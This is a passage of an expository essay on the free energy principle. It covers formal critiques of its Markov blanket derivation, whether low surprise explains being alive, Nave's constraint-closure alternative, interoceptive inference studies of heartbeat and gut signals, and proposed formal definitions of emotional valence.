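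The failure of the last two steps matters most here because they introduce inference. Biehl and colleagues prove by counterexample that step 6, taken at face value, is wrong, since for some systems no assignment of beliefs to internal states gives the required free energy. Even where step 6 holds, step 7 doesn't follow, because the divergence can stay the same as the internal state changes without being zero. One can make step 6 hold by letting the belief depend on the blanket states as well, but then it becomes trivial, because one can define the belief as the true posterior.

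Biehl and colleagues' results affect only the claim that agents that minimise free energy must emerge wherever something persists behind a blanket. They don't affect models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy, which include the burrow animal and nearly all applied work. Biehl and colleagues also don't claim to have ruled out the general ideas behind the principle.

Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in 2021 that these observations concerned an early formulation. For each state of the blanket, newer versions define an average internal state and a distribution of external states, and the average can serve as a label for the distribution. The two change together as the blanket changes, so one can read the internal average as tracking the outside. Biehl and colleagues had already noted that making beliefs depend on different variables substantially changes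 what the theory means. A cell's actual internal state at any moment may be far from the average that supposedly carries its belief.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley then asked how many systems satisfy the assumptions. They too looked at linear systems, the simplest available, and found that few do. The skin example suggests a reason, since removing its leftover correlation of 0.20 would take a further influence of exactly the right strength. Aguilera and colleagues also found that the newer versions are ambiguous between how the most likely internal state shifts as the blanket changes and how a system in that state tends to move.

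Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), who defend the principle, replied in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*. They discuss where the ambiguity came from in earlier papers and argue that Aguilera and colleagues misread the relation between surprise and free energy, especially where each reaches its minimum. But they also say the debate over the critique has significantly improved understanding of the principle's formal core and scope. The exchange still leaves premise 2 weaker than it first appeared, because persistence alone doesn't guarantee that an organism meets the conditions. A biologist can assume that it does and see whether the resulting model is any good.

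### Real boundaries or modelling tools

In 2022 Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a more philosophical objection, that writers on the principle shift between two uses of "Markov blanket". Kirchhoff and colleagues' paper contains both. They first draw a diagram of seven variables joined by arrows. The blanket of variable 5 consists of its two causes, its two effects, and the other cause of those effects. Variable 1 lies outside the blanket, so anyone who knows the values of the blanket variables can ignore variable 1 when working out variable 5. Bruineberg and colleagues call this kind of blanket, which is a tool for calculation, a Pearl blanket, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Kirchhoff and colleagues then apply the same term to the boundary of a cell, which dies if its blanket deteriorates. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a Friston blanket.

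A Pearl blanket depends on which variables the modeller chose, so a different choice may move it. *Answering Schrödinger's question* (Ramstead, Badcock and Friston, 2018) lists as examples the surface of a cell, the surfaces of the sense organs, and carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web around a province. The cell's membrane really is a boundary, but biologists learned that from microscopes and chemistry, and couldn't have learned it by finding a blanket in a model.

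In *Does the metaphysical dog wag its formal tail?*, Wiese (2022) disputes how Bruineberg and colleagues describe the literature. He denies both that philosophical arguments from the principle depend essentially on Markov blankets and that they tend to draw strong metaphysical conclusions from innocuous formal assumptions. He may be right about many authors, but an argument that doesn't get its boundary from the mathematics has to get it from biology.

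A similar question is whether the generative model is something organisms use or something scientists use to describe them. Kirchhoff and colleagues write that an organism is a model of its world and doesn't merely have one. A fish's build reflects the water it swims in, and they add that this doesn't require the fish to represent the water. In *Living models or life modelled?*, van Es (2020) distinguishes the models scientists use to understand organisms from any that organisms use to get around, and argues that the free energy principle's models should be treated as the first kind. Some who develop the mathematics come close to agreeing. *An approach to non-equilibrium statistical physics using variational Bayesian inference* (2024) calls the description of an object as performing inference a "useful explanatory fiction", which the object itself may or may not entertain.

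### Typical, persisting and viable

Even if the derivation worked perfectly, it would be about typical states, and the argument about consciousness needs viable ones. Ramstead, Badcock and Friston treat the two as the same. They call the small set of states that an organism keeps revisiting its "viability set", and write that the need to survive translates into avoiding surprise. But typicality, persistence and viability are separate properties. A state is typical if it has high probability for the system. A system persists if it goes on existing as the same distinct thing. It is viable if it stays within the limits beyond which it dies.

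| Case | In a typical state? | Persists? | Viable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Yes | Yes | It has no life to lose |
| Chronically ill animal | Yes, by its own record | Yes, for now | Only just |
| Caterpillar becoming a moth | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dying organism | No, by its record while alive | Not for long | No |

Ramstead, Badcock and Friston would exclude the stone, since they write that living systems keep returning to their characteristic states, while every other self-organising system, from snowflakes to solar systems, heads irreversibly for disorder. The solar system is an odd example, because the planets have been returning to much the same positions for billions of years. The principle has also widened since then. In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, Friston attempts a theory of every "thing" that one can statistically distinguish from other things. A stone qualifies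 if it has a Markov blanket, so low surprise can't be what makes something alive.

How surprising an ill animal's state is depends on whose probabilities are used. Suppose a healthy animal's temperature averages 38 °C and that of an animal with a chronic fever averages 40 °C, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A temperature of 40 °C is 8 nats more surprising than 38 °C by the healthy animal's record. But by the sick animal's own record, 38 °C is about 3,000 times less probable than 40 °C, so recovery would be very surprising. A defender can use the record of the whole species instead, which works for this fever but not in general. Most cod die as eggs or larvae, so by the species' record it is unsurprising for a cod to be dead a few months after it was spawned.

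The caterpillar has the opposite problem. In the pupa it breaks down much of its body and builds a new one, and it never returns to its earlier states. The insect isn't ergodic over its lifetime, yet it survives, and its life depends on the change. Ramstead, Badcock and Friston write that evolution has favoured systems that avoid internal phase transitions, meaning abrupt changes from one kind of organisation to another, but metamorphosis looks very much like such a transition.

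The definition of p\* refers to the long run, and in the long run every animal is dead, so taken literally it makes death the least surprising condition. If the probabilities come only from the animal's lifetime, its surprise rises as its viability falls, because its temperature and blood chemistry drift away from their usual values. Ramstead, Badcock and Friston speak of systems that are only "locally" ergodic, which presumably restricts the record in this way. The restriction is sensible, but it uses the fact that the animal is alive to choose the probabilities, so the probabilities can't explain what being alive consists in.

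### Paths instead of steady states

Later versions of the principle deal with the caterpillar better. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) express it in terms of the paths a system takes over time, rather than the states it tends to be in. A path can have a probability even if the system never settles into a steady pattern. The whole sequence from egg to caterpillar to moth can be unsurprising, even though the insect passes through each stage only once.

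For a system that follows step 1, the surprise of a path depends on how much the system's actual movement differs, at each moment, from the movement its rules would produce without noise. Leaving aside a technical correction, surprise grows with the square of this difference, weighted by the precision of the noise and added up over time. The least surprising path is therefore the one the system would follow if nothing random disturbed it.

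This is sound physics, and it removes the need for a steady state, but it also loosens the connection with survival. If an animal has swallowed a lethal dose of poison, its least surprising path is the one on which it dies. The path version describes the caterpillar correctly because it describes whatever a system tends to do, including things that kill it.

### The dark room

Long before these technical disputes, critics asked why an animal that minimises surprise doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay there. Nothing would happen, so its predictions would never be wrong. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark discussed this objection in a 2012 paper. The standard reply is that what counts as surprising depends on the kind of creature. A dark room might be normal for a blind cave fish, but a human expects to eat, move about and meet other people, and so would find it increasingly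 surprising.

The reply is right about what the mathematics permits. Suppose a mole's model gives darkness a probability of 0.99, and a pigeon's model gives it 0.02 during the day. A dark moment then carries 0.01 nats of surprise for the mole and 3.9 for the pigeon, so minimizing surprise keeps the mole underground and drives the pigeon out of the dark. Hunger also drives the pigeon out, because falling blood sugar is improbable under its model too. Curiosity might do the same, but Millidge and colleagues showed that this needs a separate justification.

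The difficulty is that the modeller may have got the 0.02 by watching how pigeons spend their days. If so, saying that pigeons leave dark rooms because darkness surprises them only repeats the observation. The modeller would have written 0.98 if the pigeon had stayed. On this reading, the principle is true by definition and no animal could violate it. Some of its defenders readily accept this. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022) describes Bayesian mechanics, the wider theory built on the principle, as something that "formalises the truism" that systems do, on average, what they do on average.

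A truism can still be useful. Every ball moves so that a quantity called action doesn't change under small variations of its path, and physicists use this rule to calculate the ball's motion. But the rule doesn't imply that one path is better for the ball than another, and the argument about consciousness needs a distinction of that kind by its third premise, which relies on some states being good or bad for the organism.

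A modeller can also set the preferences using physiological measurements, such as how far an animal's blood sugar can fall before its brain stops working. The claim that the animal acts to stay above that level is then testable, but its content comes from the physiology. So premise 2 is secure when it implies nothing about what is good for an organism, but making it informative about this requires biological evidence that the principle doesn't supply.

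### Rebuilding instead of staying the same

Some critics think the problems start with premise 1, if it means that an organism stays alive by keeping certain features constant. Many of them are enactivists, who think mind arises from the way an organism maintains itself. They draw on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described a living cell as producing itself, because its chemistry makes the membrane that holds the chemistry together. This sounds similar to a system that maintains its own blanket, and several authors have tried to merge the two approaches.

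Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argued in 2022 that the free energy principle and the enactive approach don't fit together. They said that what a body or mind can become depends on what has already happened to it, but a steady state has the same probabilities at all times and so leaves no room for that history. They also hold that the world helps to make up an organism's activity, rather than only sending it signals across a boundary. The path version of the principle answers at least part of the first objection, but it doesn't obviously answer the second.

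Kathryn Nave, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, has made the most detailed case of this kind. In her doctoral thesis, *Every body’s gotta eat* (Nave, 2022), she examined survival as the stability of a set of essential variables, much as Ashby had understood it. In her 2025 book, *A Drive to Survive*, she argues that organisms are inherently unstable and continually produce themselves through metabolism, and that a theory of error-correcting control misses this (as summarised in New Books Network, *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"*).

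In an interview with the neuroscientist Paul Middlebrooks, Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (2026), she says she wanted to know how something can be an error for an organism without an outside standard and without the organism simply deciding what counts. Predictive processing seemed to have an answer. On this view, certain features define an organism and have to stay the same, so it can be wrong about them, for example about the body temperature it needs, and die as a result. Nave thinks Hohwy gives the best defence of this view in a recent book. The view is also very close to the first three premises of the argument about consciousness.

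Her alternative is constraint closure, which she takes from the theoretical biologists Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and Maël Montévil. A constraint is a structure that limits a process that would happen anyway, and so makes something new possible. Expanding gas spreads in all directions, but inside a cylinder it drives a piston. In a cell, enzymes channel reactions that would otherwise run at different rates, and a membrane holds back a chemical gradient that the cell uses to store energy. These structures wear out. The constraints are closed when each depends on processes that the others make possible, so together they keep rebuilding the set.

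Nave contrasts this with a robot that seeks sunlight to charge the battery that powers its search for sunlight. The robot's processes depend on one another in a circle, but its body doesn't depend on them. It can sit in a dark cupboard for a month and start again when the light returns, whereas a cell falls apart if its energy supply stops. In her view, many definitions of self-production, including those associated with the free energy principle, are so loose that they also cover the robot.

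Frozen embryos and dried tardigrades complicate the contrast. Their metabolism almost stops, but their structure remains and they start again when conditions improve, much as the robot does. Nave could reply that they built that structure themselves and will have to rebuild it once they are active, which isn't true of the robot. That seems right, but then the difference lies in where the structure comes from and how it lasts over a whole life, rather than in what happens when the energy runs out.

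Constraint closure can account for the moth. Nave mentions a passage in the free energy literature that equates an organism's phase transitions with its death, and calls this clearly untrue. She thinks we need an account of what persists through the change, so that it counts as an adaptation and not a death. On her view, an organisation that rebuilds itself has to continue, but its parts can change and the same variables needn't stay within the same limits. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain?*, likewise deny that closure means an unchanging organisation. They argue that partial disorganisation allows an organism to reorganise in ways nobody could have listed beforehand.

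A defender of the principle might answer that one can always describe the insect atom by atom, so that no new variables appear when it grows wings. But the insect's atoms change as it feeds and excretes, so the line between internal and external states would have to keep moving. Drawing that line requires knowing which atoms currently belong to the insect, which an account of self-production is meant to explain. Nave's own objection is that a flexible enough formalism can describe anything after the fact without adding new information.

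Her position also has drawbacks. She presents much of it as conceptual analysis that needs no experiment, and concedes that many people disagree. She also says that extending the account from single cells to animals with nervous systems is extremely difficult, and that some people dislike the account because it rules out so little. In July 2026, when Middlebrooks asked how people had reacted to the book, she said she hadn't yet had any angry confrontations over it.

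Nave accepts that organisms regulate themselves. Some things have to stay stable enough for others to change, and a moth and a caterpillar both have limits of temperature and oxygen, even if those limits differ. Over the hours or days in which such limits stay the same, a model with fixed preferences may describe an animal's regulation very well. Nave accepts this use of active inference and finds it useful for connecting basic bodily control with more complex inference, but she rejects the idea that it explains what an organism is.

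## Predicting and regulating the inside of the body

Nave's concession leaves active inference much to explain. The limits within which an animal must keep its temperature, blood sugar and oxygen hardly change over a few hours, but its brain has no direct access to any of these quantities. It receives signals from stretch receptors in the gut and blood vessels, from temperature sensors, and from cells that respond to the chemistry of the blood. Each signal is noisy and has several possible causes. A pounding heart, for example, may come from climbing stairs, fright or coffee. According to the theory of interoceptive inference, the brain infers the state of the body from these signals much as it infers a scene from the light reaching the eyes.

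Seth proposed in 2013 that emotional experience rests on this kind of inference, and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett has developed a related theory. Caria and Pezzulo compare the two in *Emotion and allostatic control* (2026). In both theories, an emotion depends on what the brain takes to be causing the body's signals, so a pounding heart can be part of fear on a cliff path but involve no particular emotion on a staircase. Barrett adds that people categorize their bodily states using concepts learned from their culture. In her theory, the brain starts with a general feeling that reflects how well it is regulating the body, and a concept such as "anger" turns that feeling into a specific emotion.

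Such inferences can go wrong. Whyte and colleagues describe a simulated agent that had to categorise its own emotional states. When it strongly expected unusual bodily states from the start, as some anxious people seem to, it mistook panic for a heart attack and sadness for sickness. The modellers found at least seven faults that could reduce the agent's awareness of its emotions, so one couldn't identify the fault from poor performance alone.

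### From prediction to regulation

The brain must regulate the body as well as sense its condition. In *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, Seth and Friston (2016) extend the account of movement by prediction and reflex to the internal organs. For example, the brain predicts a certain blood pressure, and autonomic reflexes, which work without deliberate control, adjust the heart and blood vessels until signals from the body match the prediction. Because predictions change the body and signals from the changed body revise the predictions, Seth and Friston reject both the view that bodily signals cause emotional awareness and the view that emotional awareness causes the signals.

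Behaviour can also fulfil a prediction about the body. An animal short of water can retain more of it through its kidneys, or it can drink. *Autism, oxytocin and interoception* (2014) describes both routes, and compares part of the insula and the neighbouring anterior cingulate cortex to a motor cortex for the autonomic nervous system. Large cells in the insula send long fibres to the hypothalamus and brainstem, much as cells in the motor cortex send fibres to the spinal cord.

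A reflex of this kind is homeostatic, whereas allostasis changes the regulation before a deviation occurs. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* (Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues, 2016) shows what a predictive model adds with the example of strong sunlight, which heats an animal at once and dehydrates it later. An animal that can forecast the dehydration can act before it starts. Allostasis may even deliberately move a variable away from its usual value. For example, an animal that expects to meet an enemy raises its heart rate and stress hormones in advance because it will need them to fight or run.

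Stephan and colleagues suggest that the efficient way to do this is to temporarily change the reflex's set point. The reflex then corrects deviations from the new value as it would from the old one. Woods and Ramsay disputed the division between homeostasis and allostasis in 2007, arguing that predictive control doesn't distinguish the two, and some modellers use "homeostasis" for both.

### Three ways to control a temperature

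In *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015) proposed a single scheme for reflexes, habits and planned behaviour, and suggested that the more complex controllers may have evolved on top of the simpler ones. In 2022 Tschantz and colleagues simulated several kinds of bodily control separately. Whyte and colleagues describe these simulations as progressing from a reflex to a planner, with each stage needing a different generative model.

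1. **A reflex with a set point.** This is the predictive coding network from the earlier example, with a fixed set point of 38 °C and an autonomic response, such as shivering, as the action. Until the temperature deviates, the network does nothing.
2. **A set point that depends on outside cues.** The network also infers something about the surroundings, and this inference changes the set point. Suppose the sound of wind raises it to 39 °C. The animal is still at 38, but the reflex now registers an error of one degree and starts to warm the body before the cold air arrives.
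3. **Goal-directed control.** A planner of the discrete kind sits above the network and scores policies by how far the body temperatures it forecasts depart from the preferred one (zero, on the scale of the simulation). The animal can now compare fetching more nesting material with moving to another burrow.

The second stage prepares the body for cold without forecasting anything. It only links a cue to a set point, which works because cold has usually followed wind. A heating system with a timer likewise warms a house before anyone gets up. Only the third stage represents the animal's own future, so evidence that an animal adjusts its body in advance is not enough to show that it has such a representation.

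### Acting or revising the set point

When the body's temperature moves away from the set point, the agent can act or change its belief about what the temperature should be. In the simulations, which of these it did depended on the balance of precisions. In the simplified equations for the burrow animal, the body is at 36 °C and the set point, which serves as the prior, is 38 °C. The estimate settles at the average of the two, weighted by their precisions. The drive on the reflex is the difference between this estimate and the reading, multiplied by the precision of the signal.

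| Precision of the set point | Precision of the signal | Estimate | Drive on the reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 37.8 °C | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 36.2 °C | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 37.8 °C | 0.18 |

In the first row, the animal keeps its expectation and the reflex acts strongly to fulfil it. In the second, the set point is too imprecise to outweigh the signal, so the estimate drops almost to 36 and the reflex gets a tenth of the drive. Revising the belief cuts the squared-error part of free energy from 2 to 0.18, which leaves little for action to remove, although the animal is as cold as before. Tschantz and colleagues' simulated agents did the same when their set points were imprecise. Whyte and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some autistic people are hypersensitive to sensory input but have weak autonomic responses.

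In the third row, the reflex is just as weak, but for a different reason. The signal is so imprecise that the animal hardly registers the cold, and its estimate of its own temperature stays near 38. An observer couldn't tell the two failures apart from the feeble shivering alone, but could if they also knew the animal's estimate. Experiments on people try to find out something like this estimate by asking them what they feel.

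### Tapping along to the heart

Several theorists had suggested that in depression, anxiety and other disorders the brain gives bodily signals too little precision, as in the third row, or holds its prior beliefs too firmly. Smith, Kuplicki and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian computational model reveals a failure to adapt interoceptive precision estimates*, tested this by asking participants to close their eyes and press a key each time they felt their heart beat, while electrodes recorded the actual beats. Participants did this for a minute under each of three conditions. In the first, they could guess. In the second, they were to press only when they actually felt a beat. The third had the same rule, but participants also held a deep breath for as long as they could bear, up to a minute, which should make the heartbeat easier to feel. They also tapped to tones for a minute, to show how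 steadily they could follow a clear signal.

The analysis covered 52 healthy people and 382 with depression, anxiety, a substance use disorder or an eating disorder, often in combination. Smith and colleagues divided the time between heartbeats into an interval just after a beat, when a tap should come, and an interval before the next beat, when it shouldn't. They then fitted two main numbers to each person's taps, the prior belief that any given interval contained a heartbeat and the precision of the signal. Precision ranged from 0, where taps bear no relation to the beats, to 0.5, where they follow or anticipate them perfectly.

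In healthy participants, average precision rose from 0.04 at rest to 0.07 during the breath hold. The five patient groups averaged 0.03 or 0.04 during the breath hold, and none showed a significant rise. The effect of condition differed significantly between healthy participants and patients (F(2, 839) = 10.30, p < 0.001). A model with a single difference between healthy people and all patients had about 142 times more support than one in which neither group nor condition mattered, and about 800 times more than one with separate effects for each diagnosis. There was no strong evidence that patients' prior beliefs differed from those of healthy participants.

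Based on the rounded averages, healthy people and patients differed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation during the breath hold. Psychologists would usually call this a medium effect, but the difference in behaviour is small. At rest, the healthy averages imply that someone who taps after the beat would tap in 17% of the intervals after a beat and 13% of the intervals before one. During the breath hold, these rise to 23% and 14%. Even then, healthy people's precision was far below the 0.18 they reached with tones.

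The model also did only slightly better than a rule that always predicted no tap. It predicted 85% of the choices to tap or not in the second condition, while the rule would have been right about 82% of the time, because participants tapped only about 25 times in some 139 intervals.

In *Transdiagnostic failure to adapt interoceptive precision estimates*, Lavalley and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with a preregistered plan and 285 new participants, 59 of them healthy, and found the same failure to adjust precision in patients. This makes it much less likely that the original finding was due to chance, although both samples came from one research project in Tulsa and the task and model were identical. *Perceptual insensitivity to the modulation of interoceptive signals* (Smith, Feinstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar contrast but appears to draw largely on the same people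 as the first study, so it shouldn't count as another replication.

In the replication, video also showed 172 of 479 people cheating by taking their own pulse during the task. The researchers were right to exclude them, but the first study had excluded only 19 of 500 for this reason, so it may have missed some.

Even a solid difference in fitted precision has more than one possible explanation. Smith and colleagues point out that patients' brains may be correctly weighting a signal that reaches them with more noise. The task can't distinguish this from incorrect weighting. It also can't fully separate imprecise perception from erratic tapping, so they adjusted for performance with the tones, as well as for heart rate, medication and several other differences. They didn't adjust for how long each person held their breath. If patients gave up sooner, they would have had less time with a strong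 signal.

### Do heartbeat tasks measure interoception?

Much of the older evidence comes from a simpler task, in which people silently count their heartbeats and the experimenter compares the count with a recording. Someone who knows that hearts beat about 70 times a minute can do well without feeling any heartbeats. In the tapping task, healthy participants who could guess tapped 68 times on average, while their hearts beat 67 times. When Smith and colleagues told them not to guess, they tapped 19 times for 66 beats. When their taps were scored like counts in the older task, accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.28, though their hearts and nerves had not changed. In the conditions without guessing, this score was much more closely related to people's prior beliefs than to their precision.

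Researchers have tried to repair the counting task by asking people to report only the heartbeats they feel. In *Validity Concerns About the Heartbeat Counting Task Extend to Alcohol Use disorder*, Billaux, Desmedt and colleagues (2025) examined the original and adapted versions in 48 patients with severe alcohol use disorder and 41 healthy controls, and reported that the concerns about validity apply to this disorder too. In *Does contingent biofeedback improve cardiac interoception?*, Rominger, Graßmann and colleagues (2021) instead replaced the counting task with one that requires people to discriminate their heartbeats, to retest a large reported benefit of biofeedback training.

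Tapping is harder to fake than counting, because the taps have to come at the right moments and a good guess at the overall rate doesn't help. But accurate tapping doesn't guarantee that the information comes from inside the body, because people can sometimes feel their pulse through the skin, for instance where a clip presses on it.

It is unclear how much heartbeat tasks reveal about awareness of the rest of the body. *Beyond heartbeats* (2026) reports that autistic people describe hunger that arrives late, difficulty telling pain from anxiety, and a heartbeat they notice under stress but not at rest. These experiences do not closely match scores on heart tasks. In the Tulsa data, a person's precision in one heartbeat condition was only weakly related to their precision in another, so it would be rash to treat this precision as a stable trait, let alone a measure of bodily awareness in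 general.

### A vibrating capsule

In heartbeat tasks, experimenters don't control the signal. They could control signals from the gut better, but the older methods have problems. According to *Gastrointestinal Interoception in Eating Disorders* (2022), inflating a balloon in the stomach or bowel is invasive and may distress patients with eating disorders, while asking people to drink water until they feel full works only once per session and so provides too little data for a model.

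A capsule that vibrates after being swallowed avoids both problems. In a 2021 study by Ryan Smith's group, participants reported whether they felt vibrations of different strengths while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers fitted the same simple type of model they had used for the heartbeats. Whyte and colleagues report that people with higher fitted precision had larger brain responses over the parietal and occipital areas, at the back of the head, and that precision was also related to reaction times. The model was fitted only to the participants' reports, so these relationships are a real test. They support the claim that precision affects the size of the brain's response, which the heartbeat studies could not test because they had no brain recordings.

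The location of the vibrations is less certain. A related capsule study, *Parieto-occipital ERP indicators of gut mechanosensation in humans* (2023), notes that the stomach and the first part of the intestine differ in their nerves and in their sensitivity to touch. Its researchers located the capsule only on a separate visit and only in some participants, so they couldn't tell which organ a given response came from.

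*Gastrointestinal Interoception and Relapse in Anorexia Nervosa* (2026) used the capsule with women in hospital who had regained weight after restrictive anorexia. These women detected ordinary vibrations less accurately than healthy women did. In the fitted model, they had stronger prior beliefs that no vibration would come, and they learned abnormally from the vibrations they received. The overall size of the brain response did not differ between the groups. Several measures from the task and from questionnaires predicted relapse six months later, so the method may be useful in the clinic even if the theory is wrong.

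This result doesn't fit neatly with the heartbeat studies, where patients differed from healthy people in precision and there was no strong evidence of a difference in priors. The first heartbeat sample included only 14 people with eating disorders, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But they count against the idea that the same fault occurs in every organ and every diagnosis. *Rumble Recognition* (Savage, Longley and colleagues, 2026) introduces another gut test, based on discriminating the sounds of the gut.

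### Fitted precision and feeling

The simulations and the experiments address different halves of the theory. The simulated agents of Tschantz and colleagues regulate a temperature, but Whyte and colleagues call the work a proof of principle, and it isn't based on measurements of real animals. The models fitted to taps and vibrations are based on measurements, but they describe only how people infer and report bodily signals, and include no action that could speed up a heart. Higher precision in such a model supports the view that people weigh bodily signals by their reliability, which many Bayesian theories of perception share. It doesn't show whether the brain controls the heart by predicting it. Whyte and colleagues cite one finding closer to regulation, a 2021 study by Corcoran and others in which people's heart rate fell as what they perceived became more ambiguous.

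None of this yet concerns whether regulation is felt, and the heartbeat studies give two reasons to doubt that fitted precision could show it. First, only about 35% of people seem to perceive their heartbeat accurately at rest, by an estimate that Smith and colleagues cite, but the hearts of the other 65% are regulated just as continuously. Second, precision may not track how intensely people feel their heartbeat, which participants rated from 0 to 100 after each minute. In healthy people the average rating rose from 18 in the second condition to 38 during the breath hold. In patients with both depression and anxiety it rose from 25 to 41, although their precision, which was supposed to track the heartbeat signal, did not rise significantly.

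People with higher precision tended to report more intense heartbeats. But the same kind of measure also describes how well someone taps to a tone, which the body doesn't need to regulate. During a long breath hold, the need for air becomes hard to bear, but the participants rated their heartbeats, which may have felt strong or faint without feeling good or bad.

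## Valence: how a model can register better and worse

A brain can correctly estimate the state of the body without judging that state good or bad. A pounding heart, for example, can accompany fright or delight. Accurate estimation is therefore not enough for premise 3 of the argument about consciousness, which claims that regulation makes some states better and others worse for the organism. This positive or negative character is usually called valence. *Metacognitive Feelings* sorts the predictive theories of emotion into two compatible families. Theories of interoceptive inference describe how the brain controls the organs, while theories about the rise and fall of prediction error offer a quantity that could correspond to valence.

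Researchers have proposed several such quantities. Each is a form of "modelled valence", meaning a variable in a model. Whether any of them accompanies felt valence, the experience of something as pleasant or unpleasant, is a separate question.

### What valence is not

Arousal is how activated or alert someone is, regardless of whether they feel good or bad. *Affect, desire and interpretation* describes Barrett's version of a grid that many psychologists use, with valence on one axis and arousal on the other. Excited anticipation and anxiety are both high in arousal, while relaxed happiness and despair are both low. A measure of agitation alone therefore can't distinguish anticipation from anxiety.

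Valence also differs from preferences and rewards, because it can change while they stay the same. The burrow animal's preferred probability of a cold signal stays at 0.05 whether the animal is warm or freezing. A reward is a number attached to an outcome, but the same meal can be a treat or a disappointment, depending on what the diner expected.

Valence also differs from emotion concepts such as "sadness" or "panic". *Simulating Emotions* models how an agent might learn such concepts. As Whyte and colleagues describe the work, the simulated agents began without knowing which bodily states went with which emotions, and learned the connections over hundreds of trials, a kind of artificial childhood. Agents whose childhood consisted mostly of one emotion, such as sadness, were later worse at inferring emotions, even after they had encountered others. But the modellers gave the agents valence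 ready-made, as one of their observations. The model therefore shows how an agent could learn to classify a bad state as sadness, but not what makes the state bad.

### Falling free energy

The oldest of the formal proposals is also the simplest. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence as the speed at which free energy falls:

valence = −dF/dt

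Valence is positive when free energy is falling and negative when it is rising. The model has several levels, from raw sensation up to abstract matters such as social rank, each with its own free energy and valence. The same event can therefore be good at one level and bad at another.

Joffily and Coricelli then look at whether the change is speeding up or slowing down, which gives them seven basic states.

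| Free energy | State |
|---|---|
| Falling faster and faster | Hope |
| Falling, but more slowly | Happiness |
| Rising faster and faster | Fear |
| Rising, but more slowly | Unhappiness |
| Stops rising and starts to fall | Relief |
| Stops falling and starts to rise | Disappointment |
| Constant | Neutral, at a high or low level of surprise |

Suppose free energy falls from 2.0 to 1.6, then to 1.0, then to 0.8. The drop grows from 0.4 to 0.6, so the agent is hopeful. The drop then shrinks to 0.2, so the agent is now happy.

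In this theory, valence also adjusts the agent's learning rate. If the agent's predictions are getting worse, the world may have changed, and the agent should give more weight to recent evidence. Negative valence therefore raises the learning rate and positive valence lowers it. A later paper, *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024), summarises this relationship the wrong way round. A constant term, which Joffily and Coricelli call mood, has a similar effect over a longer time.

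They tested the idea on simulated agents that watched 320 results from a slot machine. The machine paid out half the time for 100 trials, switched between 90% and 10% every 20 trials, and then repeated the first 100 results. A simple agent without valence or mood settled on an estimate of 50% and missed the changes. A slightly negative mood was enough to make it follow them, and sensitivity to valence made it follow them faster. The valence-sensitive agent did about as well as a more complicated agent that explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was, and was steadier at the end.

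Philosophers usually distinguish hope and fear from happiness and unhappiness by how uncertain the person is. The definitions in the table above don't mention uncertainty, but in 100 repetitions of the simulation, the agents were still more uncertain after hope or fear than after happiness or unhappiness. In the changeable stage, the average variance of their estimates was 1.07 after hope or fear and 0.69 after happiness or unhappiness.

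Under this definition, though, valence can be positive while regulation fails. The burrow animal with an imprecise set point cut its free energy from 2 to 0.18 by revising its belief about how warm it ought to be, and stayed just as cold. Its valence would have been positive the whole time. Falling free energy means that the model and the evidence are coming to agree, which is good for the animal only if the agreement doesn't come from abandoning a set point it needs to maintain.

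### Affective charge

Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, connect valence to action instead. They identify it with a change in the agent's confidence in its policies, which they call affective charge. Before an observation, the agent gives each policy a probability based on its expected free energy, G:

π₀ ∝ exp(−γG)

Here γ is the precision of expected free energy. At a high precision, the agent strongly favours the policy with the lowest score, and at a low precision it spreads its bets. After the observation, the agent also takes into account how well each policy predicted what happened, which gives new probabilities, π. The charge is

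AC = (π₀ − π) · G

The charge is the average score before the observation minus the average score after it. Low scores are good, so the charge is positive when the evidence shifts the agent towards its better policies. Whyte and colleagues describe the same sign convention in terms of expected model evidence, which rises as G falls. In papers that write G with the opposite sign, the subtraction has to be reversed.

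If two policies have scores of 2 and 4 and the precision is 1, the prior probability of the better one is 0.88. An observation about 2.6 times as likely under the better policy raises this to 0.95, while one about five times as likely under the worse policy lowers it to 0.60. In the last two columns, the charge changes the precision by a simple rule that subtracts the charge from the inverse of the precision.

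| Observation | Better policy | Average G | Charge | New precision | Better policy next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.88 | 2.24 | | 1 | |
| Encouraging | 0.95 | 2.10 | +0.14 | 1.16 | 0.91 |
| Discouraging | 0.60 | 2.80 | −0.56 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The agent relies more on its scores after good news and less after bad news. When it relies on them less, it tries other options more often, and any habits it has learned gain influence. An agent that already trusts a good policy also has less to gain than to lose. For this agent, becoming certain of the better policy would give a charge of only +0.24, while losing all confidence in it would give −1.76.

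Hesp and colleagues add an upper level to the model. This level treats the direction of the charge as an observation and infers whether the agent is in a positive or negative valence state, which sets the agent's expectation of its own precision. They simulated an animal in a T-shaped maze and moved the reward partway through. According to Pattisapu and colleagues' summary, positive valence led to riskier choices, and moving the reward produced negative valence and more cautious exploration. Whyte and colleagues report that the upper level improved performance when the reward moved, because it gave the agent a running estimate of how far to trust its model of what its actions do.

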